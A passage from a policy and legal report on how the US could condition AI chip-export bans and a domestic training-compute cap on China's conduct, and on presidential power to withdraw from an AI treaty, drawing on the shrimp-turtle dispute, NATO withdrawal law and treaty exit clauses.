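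The wording of the condition would matter more under his approach. Whether China has banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP is a factual question, but whether it is "developing AI responsibly" is largely a policy question, to which Lamar's objection from 1892 would apply.

The 2026 tariff ruling makes it harder for a president to create a similar device without Congress. Trump had used emergency tariffs to press other countries to go along with his foreign policy, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). He lost that tool when the US Supreme Court held that the 1977 emergency act does not authorise tariffs. The three justices who invoked the major questions doctrine left open how it applies to foreign-affairs powers other than tariffs. They pointed out that when Congress delegates the power to set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and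 sets limits, such as 50 percent in one law and 15 percent for 150 days in another.

If Congress wanted tariffs on goods from countries without AI safety laws, it would need to authorise them explicitly, preferably with a maximum rate. It could ban chip exports to those countries or require licences for them, but it could not tax them, because the Constitution forbids export taxes.

### What happened to the shrimp ban

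The State Department at first applied the shrimp ban to only 14 countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave them three years to phase in nets that let turtles escape. Earth Island Institute wanted the ban applied everywhere. In 1993 the appeals court rejected the group's claim about negotiations and sent its claim about imports to the Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases. In December 1995 that court ruled that Congress had not limited the ban to one region. It ordered the department to apply the ban worldwide by May 1996, and refused a request for another year.

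The same group, suing under the same law, failed to make officials negotiate but forced them to block imports. Judges are used to deciding which goods may enter the country. They gave officials more freedom over the details, and in 2002 an appeals court let the department admit individual shipments of shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets even when the exporting country was not certified. That protected responsible fishermen but gave their governments less reason to protect turtles.

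The ban helped produce the 1996 turtle convention among the countries in the Americas that it first applied to. Other countries changed their rules without a treaty. Thailand, for instance, required its trawlers to use the nets and won certification.

It also led India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand to complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which reviews the decisions of trade panels, accepted that protecting turtles could justify an import ban but found that the United States had applied this one unfairly. American officials had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas, which got three years to adapt, but not with the four complainants, which got about four months. The department had also demanded essentially the same programme everywhere and had refused certification without a hearing or written reasons.

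The United States kept the law but enforced it differently. From 1999 the department accepted programmes that used other methods but were as effective as the American one at protecting turtles. American officials also joined talks on turtles in the Indian Ocean, which produced a non-binding memorandum. Malaysia complained again, but in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States. It said American officials had to negotiate in good faith, but did not have to reach an agreement before enforcing the ban.

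Congress had therefore managed to avoid an unenforceable order to negotiate, only for trade law to create a reason to negotiate anyway.

### Two bills on chip exports

An AI law could restrict exports the way the turtle law restricted imports, since most developers want American-designed chips. Two Senate bills from 2026 would restrict chip sales, but only one would make the restriction depend on the AI laws of the buyer's country.

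The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a set of protections for the public. Section 4 would also require the commerce secretary to ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to "any country that does not have in effect statutes or regulations that are comparable" to those protections. The aim is to stop a global race, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

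The condition would be hard to meet. To match those protections, a country would need a government review of AI products before release, and policies to prevent job losses and share the wealth from AI. It would also need rules ensuring that new data centres create union jobs, receive no subsidies and do not raise electricity bills. Sponsors' summaries make the list sound shorter. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) mentions only "equivalent safety and environmental laws". Even the European Union does not require governments to approve every AI product before release, so its members, like China, would probably lose access to the chips.

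The export ban would also begin on the day the bill became law, before Congress had passed the American protections. Other countries would have to match laws that did not yet exist, and the United States would be asking more of them than it had done itself. The bill also leaves out the third part of the device. The commerce secretary would have to decide which countries qualified, but the bill has no certification procedure, deadline or way to waive the ban for an ally. Courts stopped deferring to officials' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so judges might end up deciding what "comparable" means.

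Sanders's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. When the sponsors announced the bill, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either house.

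The second bill, S. 4456, has more support across the parties. Jim Banks introduced it on April 30 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), exporters would need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or owned by a parent company based there. Officials would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if they sent it in the summer. They would have to certify, among other things:

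- that there are enforceable ways to ensure the buyer "has not, does not, and will not support or enable" those countries' military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
- that the sale would not reduce the American lead in installed computing power over the buyer's country;
- that it would not harm American national security.

Officials would have to deny all such licences until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning "the artificial intelligence race". They could never license the most powerful chips. Going by Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 falls just below the threshold for that ban, so officials could still license it.

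None of these conditions concerns a country's AI safety laws, so banning large training runs would bring China no closer to getting the chips. The bill could even weaken a later attempt to influence China, because a president could no longer offer the best chips in return for a limit on training. The bill's certification procedure is much more careful than the one in Sanders's bill, though, and a sponsor could reuse it with a different condition. Both bills, like the other pending AI bills, expire with this Congress in January.

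A ban on chip exports that depends on other countries' AI laws could also start another trade dispute. WTO rules restrict export bans as well as import bans, and China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in 2022. The United States answers such complaints by citing an exception for national security. That would be a natural defence for S. 4456 but a strained one for a condition about union jobs. The practical risk is smaller than in 1998 because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing it.

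### A training cap that depends on China

Congress has already limited a strategic technology at home on the condition that other countries held back too. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that paused American nuclear tests, allowed a few more, and then banned them after September 30, 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, which lifted the ban, although the United States did not resume testing then. The law needed no certification because instruments around the world can detect an underground nuclear explosion, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting an AI training run.

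A domestic cap of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the training-cap agreement, would therefore need an official to judge what China was doing. Congress could arrange this in at least three ways:

| Design | American position at first | What changes it | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed cap | No cap | The official certifies that China has an equivalent ban | There is never a cap |
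| Renewable cap | Cap applies at once | The cap lapses unless the official certifies each year that China complies | The cap ends after a year |
| Lapsing cap | Cap applies at once | The official finds that China has allowed a larger run | The cap stays |

The last column may matter most, because a president who opposed limits could defeat the delayed cap, or end the renewable one, by having officials certify nothing. The lapsing cap stays in force if officials do nothing, but American companies could remain bound while China ignored the limit. Senators who distrust China would probably accept only the delayed cap.

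If Congress delayed a cap until China's was in force, and China made its cap wait for the American one, neither would ever start. Congress could avoid this by requiring only that China had enacted an equivalent cap, and by setting a date on which both would begin.

The official also needs a condition that someone can check. The commerce secretary could read a published Chinese law and confirm the limit, the penalties and the agency in charge, but compliance would be much harder to confirm. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, about 1,600 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a week, and without inspectors American intelligence could easily miss them. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to monitor, because a run of that size would take 16,000 chips about ten weeks, but it would permit far more capable models.

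Congress could reduce the risk of another mistaken proclamation by borrowing from S. 4456. The secretary would have to send Congress the evidence 30 days before certifying, along with a separate assessment from the director of national intelligence if the intelligence agencies disagreed. Congress could also provide for a fast vote on a bill to reverse the certification, but it could not give one house a veto, because the Supreme Court has ruled that out.

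Courts would review some of this, and how much would depend partly on which official Congress chose to make the certifications. Companies usually challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the act does not cover the president, so a developer could more easily challenge a certification by the commerce secretary than one by the president.

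Even then, the developer would probably lose on the facts. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), conservation groups sued the commerce secretary for refusing to certify that Japan was undermining international whaling limits. Certification would have cut Japan's fishing rights in American waters by at least half. The secretary had instead used that threat to get Japan to agree to stop commercial whaling by 1988. The Supreme Court was willing to interpret the statute even though the case affected foreign relations. It ruled five to four that the statute allowed the secretary to make the deal instead of certifying Japan.

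So a court would probably decide whether the secretary had asked the questions about China that the statute required, such as whether the ban covered military runs. It would be reluctant to reject the secretary's answers, especially if they rested on secret intelligence. The president's lawyers would have less to object to than if Congress ordered negotiations, because Congress would be regulating American companies and asking an official for a finding, not telling diplomats what to do.

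### Parallel laws instead of an agreement

If China passed a matching cap, the two laws together could achieve some of what the training-cap agreement would. The American law would be an ordinary bill, so it would not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the two governments would not have to agree on a common text. American officials would enforce the American cap, which would avoid most of the problems with foreign inspectors and an international body that could change the limits. Congress could also raise or lower the American cap without asking China, though China might then do the same with its own.

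But American officials would have no right to enter a Chinese data centre. If China failed to enforce its own law, the United States could protest, but China would not have broken a promise and there would be no dispute procedure. China would be in the same position if Congress repealed the American cap. A leader could accidentally bind their country by making a clear public commitment. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

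Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules. Governments will probably have to cooperate to verify limits, because the supply chain for AI chips is global. Harm from AI can cross borders, and competition may lead countries to neglect safety. Conditional laws deal best with competition, since neither country has to stay bound if the other openly drops its limit. They do little about verification, and they protect Americans from harm that starts abroad only if enough other countries pass similar laws.

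In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps eight days later. Together they took thousands of weapons out of service far faster than a treaty would have allowed. But neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its commitments. The United States would have even less evidence of whether another country was limiting AI, because a government may not know about every training run on its territory, whereas it can count its own warheads.

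Congress could plan for this by treating a conditional cap as a first stage. The statute could replace the secretary's annual certification with inspectors' findings if the United States and China later made a binding agreement that included inspections, and the Senate or both houses approved it. Until then, the secretary would have to judge China's compliance without inspections.

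## Who can take the United States out of an AI agreement?

A president can probably take the United States out of an AI treaty without asking the Senate, if the treaty allows withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it. If Congress has forbidden it, the answer is unknown, because no court has ruled on such a law. A president cannot repeal a statute, so if Congress had written a training cap into American law, the cap could stay in force after the country left the agreement.

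Article II of the Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. Under international law, a country may leave a treaty that permits withdrawal by following the treaty's own procedure, and a head of state has the authority to give notice. The North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, for example, lets a member leave one year after notifying the United States government.

### From shared decisions to presidential ones

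In 1798, when war with France looked likely, Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States, and President John Adams signed it. These were the first treaties the United States ended. Thomas Jefferson concluded that only an act of the legislature could end a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), many later commentators have treated the law as an oddity because Congress has never again tried to end a treaty without having the president notify the other country. Some also see it as a use of Congress's war powers.

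For the rest of the nineteenth century the branches usually acted together. Congress, or occasionally the Senate alone, authorised or instructed the president to give notice of withdrawal, or approved notice he had already given. After Congress called for an end to a treaty with Britain over the Oregon territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that he and the president had a duty to comply.

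President McKinley's administration broke with this practice in 1899, when it ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own. Coolidge's did the same in 1927 with an anti-smuggling convention with Mexico. Such withdrawals became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and were the norm by the end of the century. Congress did not give up its role entirely. In 1986 it ordered the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa. The Reagan administration questioned whether the order was constitutional but obeyed it, as Jack Goldsmith recounts in Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*

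### Goldwater v. Carter

The question reached the Supreme Court after President Carter decided to recognise the People's Republic of China. The United States had a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could end on a year's notice. In 1978 Congress stated in a law that the president should consult it before changing policy on the treaty, but this "sense of Congress" was not binding. That December, without Congress's consent, Carter announced that he would end the treaty. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued.

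A trial judge ruled that Carter could not act alone, and an appeals court ruled that he could. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the justices set aside the appeals court's decision and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case, without hearing oral argument. Six justices supported that result, for different reasons:

- William Rehnquist and three others called the dispute a political question. The Constitution has no rule for ending treaties, they reasoned, and different treaties might call for different procedures.
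- Lewis Powell thought courts could decide such a dispute, but that this one had come too early, because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision.
- Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result and gave no reasons.

Two of the other three justices wanted to hear argument first. William Brennan would have ruled for Carter.

No explanation had the support of five justices, and the appeals court's ruling in Carter's favour no longer counted as precedent. The justices therefore left undecided who may end a treaty. The defence treaty still ended on schedule, as Carter wanted.

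Lower courts have since relied on Rehnquist's opinion. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed a challenge by Representative Dennis Kucinich and other House members to President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, partly because he considered the dispute a political question.

### Can Congress forbid a withdrawal?

Powell had written that if Congress formally challenged a president's authority to end a treaty, the Court would have a duty to resolve the issue. Congress created the conditions for such a dispute in 2023, in section 1250A of the annual defence act. The section bars the president from suspending, terminating, denouncing or withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes a law allowing it. It also forbids spending money on an unapproved withdrawal and requires at least 180 days' notice to the foreign-affairs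 committees. It appears to be the first statute to bar a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. Marco Rubio, one of its sponsors, is now secretary of state, and his department would ordinarily send the notice.

The Justice Department had already rejected such limits in a dispute over the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members make unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory. Members had to give six months' notice before withdrawing. In 2019 Congress required the secretaries of state and defence to notify it 120 days before the United States gave that notice. In May 2020 President Trump gave notice without waiting the 120 days.

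The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) concluded that Congress could not even delay Trump's notice of withdrawal. It reasoned that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to conduct diplomacy and carry out treaties, and that using a treaty's exit clause is part of both. The president may decline to ratify a treaty even after the Senate consents to it, and the office thought that leaving one was a similar kind of decision. It also relied on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the passport case, in which the Supreme Court said the nation must "speak with one voice" when it recognises foreign governments.

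Presidents had claimed for a century that they could leave treaties when Congress was silent. The 2020 opinion appears to be the first in which the executive publicly claimed that Congress could not stop them. The history therefore supports the executive less than its lawyers suggest, because long acceptance of presidents withdrawing on their own does not show that Congress accepted that only presidents have the power to decide.

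Opponents of the opinion also point to the Supremacy Clause, which makes both treaties and statutes supreme law. They argue that if ending a statute takes the same process as passing one, ending a treaty should require at least the Senate's consent. The executive's lawyers reply that presidents may dismiss many officials whose appointment needed the Senate's consent. Goldsmith offers a narrower argument for Congress, suggesting that a rule on leaving treaties could be a "necessary and proper" law for carrying out the power to make them.

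A president who took the United States out of NATO in defiance of section 1250A would be acting against the express will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest under the Youngstown test. But the Congressional Research Service found no precedent that clearly settles the question and thought both sides would have serious arguments. Goldsmith doubted that the Supreme Court would accept the 2020 opinion but thought a president would probably get away with leaving.

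That is mainly because few people, if any, could sue. Courts are now less likely to call the dispute a political question, since it would concern whether a statute is constitutional. But a challenger has to show a specific personal injury, and withdrawal from NATO would affect the whole country. A lawsuit authorised by the House or Senate would have a better chance. An early version of section 1250A included a process for authorising one, but Congress dropped that process from the final text.

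In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that by October senior officials were saying they had "no plans" to abandon the allies. It also describes a bill that Democrat Jimmy Panetta and Republican Joe Wilson introduced in September. The bill would end any move to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it. It would also create a faster route to court, which the 2023 law lacks.

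Congress could copy section 1250A into an AI statute and allow either house to sue. Without that permission, a lawsuit over withdrawal from the training-cap agreement would be even less likely than one over withdrawal from NATO, because American developers would have the most direct interest in the outcome and most of them would gain from leaving. If the United States left the testing agreement, someone might be better placed to sue, such as an auditing firm that lost its business as a result.

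Even a successful lawsuit could come too late to keep the United States in the agreement. Other governments would probably accept a president's notice of withdrawal as valid, whatever American law required. If the notice period ran out before the courts ruled, the withdrawal would take effect, and the United States might need China's consent to return.

Senators could also attach a limit on withdrawal when they consent to an AI treaty. In 1979 the Office of Legal Counsel considered a proposed reservation to SALT II that would have made termination depend on the Senate's approval. A president who accepted such a condition would find it politically awkward to ignore, but a later president could cite the 2020 opinion to justify ignoring it.

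### Leaving the climate convention, and returning

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the UN climate convention, along with more than 60 other agreements and organisations. The Senate had consented to the convention in 1992 without opposition. The UN has confirmed that it received formal notice, and the exit takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to OKdiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. The United States will be the first country to leave the convention.

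In the mainstream view, a president may withdraw from a treaty if international law allows it and neither a statute nor the Senate's resolution of consent has limited withdrawal. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, and Jean Galbraith describe this view in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*. The U.S. withdrawal from the U.N. climate convention appears to meet these conditions. Harold Koh argues instead for a "mirror image" principle, under which leaving an agreement should require the same kind of approval as joining it. Either Congress or two thirds of the Senate would then have to approve withdrawal from a treaty. No court has adopted this rule.

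Lawyers also disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without another Senate vote. Biniaz and Galbraith think the 1992 consent remains in effect unless the Senate repeals it. Nevitt and Patel agree in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026), arguing that nothing in the Senate's resolution limits its consent to a single, unbroken membership. A president could instead seek new Senate consent, ask both houses for approval, or try to join on presidential authority alone.

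The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that supported the withdrawal, argues the opposite in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris*. It says a president would need a new Senate vote to return to the convention, and therefore to the Paris Agreement, which is open only to the convention's members. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Inside Climate News that the law on both leaving and rejoining is unsettled (*As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*).

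The case for rejoining on the Senate's old vote is reasonable, but doing so would help less with an AI cap than with the climate convention. The convention still has nearly every other country as a member and lets a returning country back in after 90 days. If the United States left a training cap and China then left too, there would be no agreement to rejoin. Even if the agreement survived, the AI systems it was meant to prevent might already exist by the time the United States returned. Senators who wanted a new vote could settle the legal question in advance by stating in the resolution that their consent ends if the United States withdraws.

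### What stays in force at home

The table compares how American commitments end under current practice. It assumes that any binding agreement allows withdrawal.

| Form | Who can end it | What happens to American law |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president; disputed if Congress or the Senate has set limits | Self-executing provisions stop applying, but implementing statutes remain |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, according to executive branch lawyers; some scholars would require Congress | The approving statute remains, except for parts written to lapse |
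| Sole executive agreement | The president | Existing statutes remain |
| Non-binding commitment | The president, at any time and without legal notice | Existing statutes remain |
| Domestic statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | The rule ends on repeal |

The main authority on leaving congressional-executive agreements is a 2018 Office of Legal Counsel opinion on NAFTA. According to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*, the office concluded that Trump could leave NAFTA without further legislation because Congress had authorised the president to carry it out and set no limits on withdrawal. The office also noted that the trade law under which NAFTA was negotiated required such agreements to allow termination on notice (Office of Legal Counsel, 2018). An agreement approved by both houses is therefore not necessarily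 harder to leave than a treaty.

A president who withdrew from an agreement would not repeal the statutes that implement it, because that would take another act of Congress. If a president left NATO, for example, the laws providing special visas for NATO officials would remain law. Even the 2020 Open Skies opinion accepts that Congress controls domestic law. It objected to a rule about a president's dealings with other governments, whereas a ban on large training runs in the United States would be domestic law.

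A training cap would therefore survive withdrawal if Congress wrote it as an independent rule. American companies would remain under the cap while China was free to ignore it, so many members of Congress would want the cap to lapse when the agreement ended. Congress included a similar provision in NAFTA's implementing act, under which central parts of the act would stop applying to any country that left NAFTA.

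A cap that lapses when the United States withdraws from the agreement lets the president end a domestic law without Congress. A president who disliked the cap would only have to send China a notice of withdrawal and wait for it to take effect. Congress could avoid this by making the cap lapse if China withdrew or broke the agreement, but not if the United States withdrew first. It could also keep the cap in force for a year after an American withdrawal, which would give Congress time to decide whether to keep it.

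Conversely, Congress could repeal the cap while the United States remained in the agreement. The country would then breach the agreement as soon as it let a company exceed the limit.

### Exit terms for a training cap

An agreement's withdrawal terms can slow a president down more reliably than American law can. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, but under its terms no country could give notice during the first three years, and notice took another year to take effect. The United States remained a party until November 2020, and President Biden brought it back in February 2021, so it was outside for less than four months. The Iran deal was non-binding and had no notice period, so when Trump left it in May 2018, he could begin restoring sanctions at once.

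If an agreement has no exit clause, a country generally needs the consent of all the other parties to leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A country can also argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but the test is strict. A cap with no exit clause would look more permanent, although a government that badly wanted to leave might break it.

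*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examined this problem for a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO. It reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified when its purpose would be achieved and it could end. Their exit terms mainly covered a country that wanted to leave early. Several nuclear treaties, for example, let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

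Finke would add conditions for raising the cap as AI became safer. He prefers conditions based on progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, because they track the danger best. These conditions are hard to define. If an expert council judged that the risk had fallen, governments could disagree with its reasoning. A long period without AI accidents would be easier to observe, but it would be weak evidence about the safety of models not yet trained.

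He therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years, during which a new international organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

A government could also leave early, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre had taken roughly that long, so a departing government could start building in time to stay ahead. He cites a study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent of which had notice periods of four months or less. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic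 chance of developing frontier AI.

A four-month notice period protects a country that leaves the agreement better than one that stays. A company with 16,000 H100 chips ready could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP about a week after the notice expired. The government that stayed would have less than five months to detect the preparations and decide how to respond. Congress would also have little time to pass a law against the withdrawal, let alone override a veto. A twelve-month notice period would give both more time, but it would also hold a government to the cap for longer while an outsider caught up.

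Because of the five-year limit, a president who opposed the cap would not need to withdraw and could let it expire by refusing an extension. Section 1250A offers no model for forcing a president to agree to an extension. A president who supported the cap might be able to extend it alone if the Senate had consented to a text that allowed this. In 2021 Biden extended New START for five years without returning to the Senate, because the treaty already allowed the extension.

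### Would Senate consent reassure China?

Nyarko's finding that treaties have lasted longer than congressional-executive agreements is the best evidence that the Senate's consent makes a promise more durable. But the vote itself may not be the cause. Presidents may choose treaties for agreements they already expect to last, and an agreement with 67 supporters in the Senate probably faces less opposition to begin with.

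Presidents have withdrawn even from treaties that the Senate approved almost unanimously, including the ABM Treaty and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Trump left five Senate-approved treaties in his first term, and Biden ended a tax treaty with Hungary. Nevitt and Patel argue that allies and adversaries cannot rely on American commitments that may disappear whenever the administration changes.

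Chinese negotiators would still have some reason to prefer a treaty. Winning Republican and Democratic votes in the Senate would show that the promise has support in both parties, so the next president would be less likely to want to leave. The same senators could also help pass the domestic ban. But if China's main worry were a sudden reversal, a long notice period and an independent statute would offer more protection than the Senate's vote alone.

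Even a statute depends on the president to enforce it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok unless its owner sold it. Three days later Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times. A president who had withdrawn from a training cap could try the same with the domestic ban. Developers who relied on that would risk prosecution under a later president for training runs they completed while the ban was still law.
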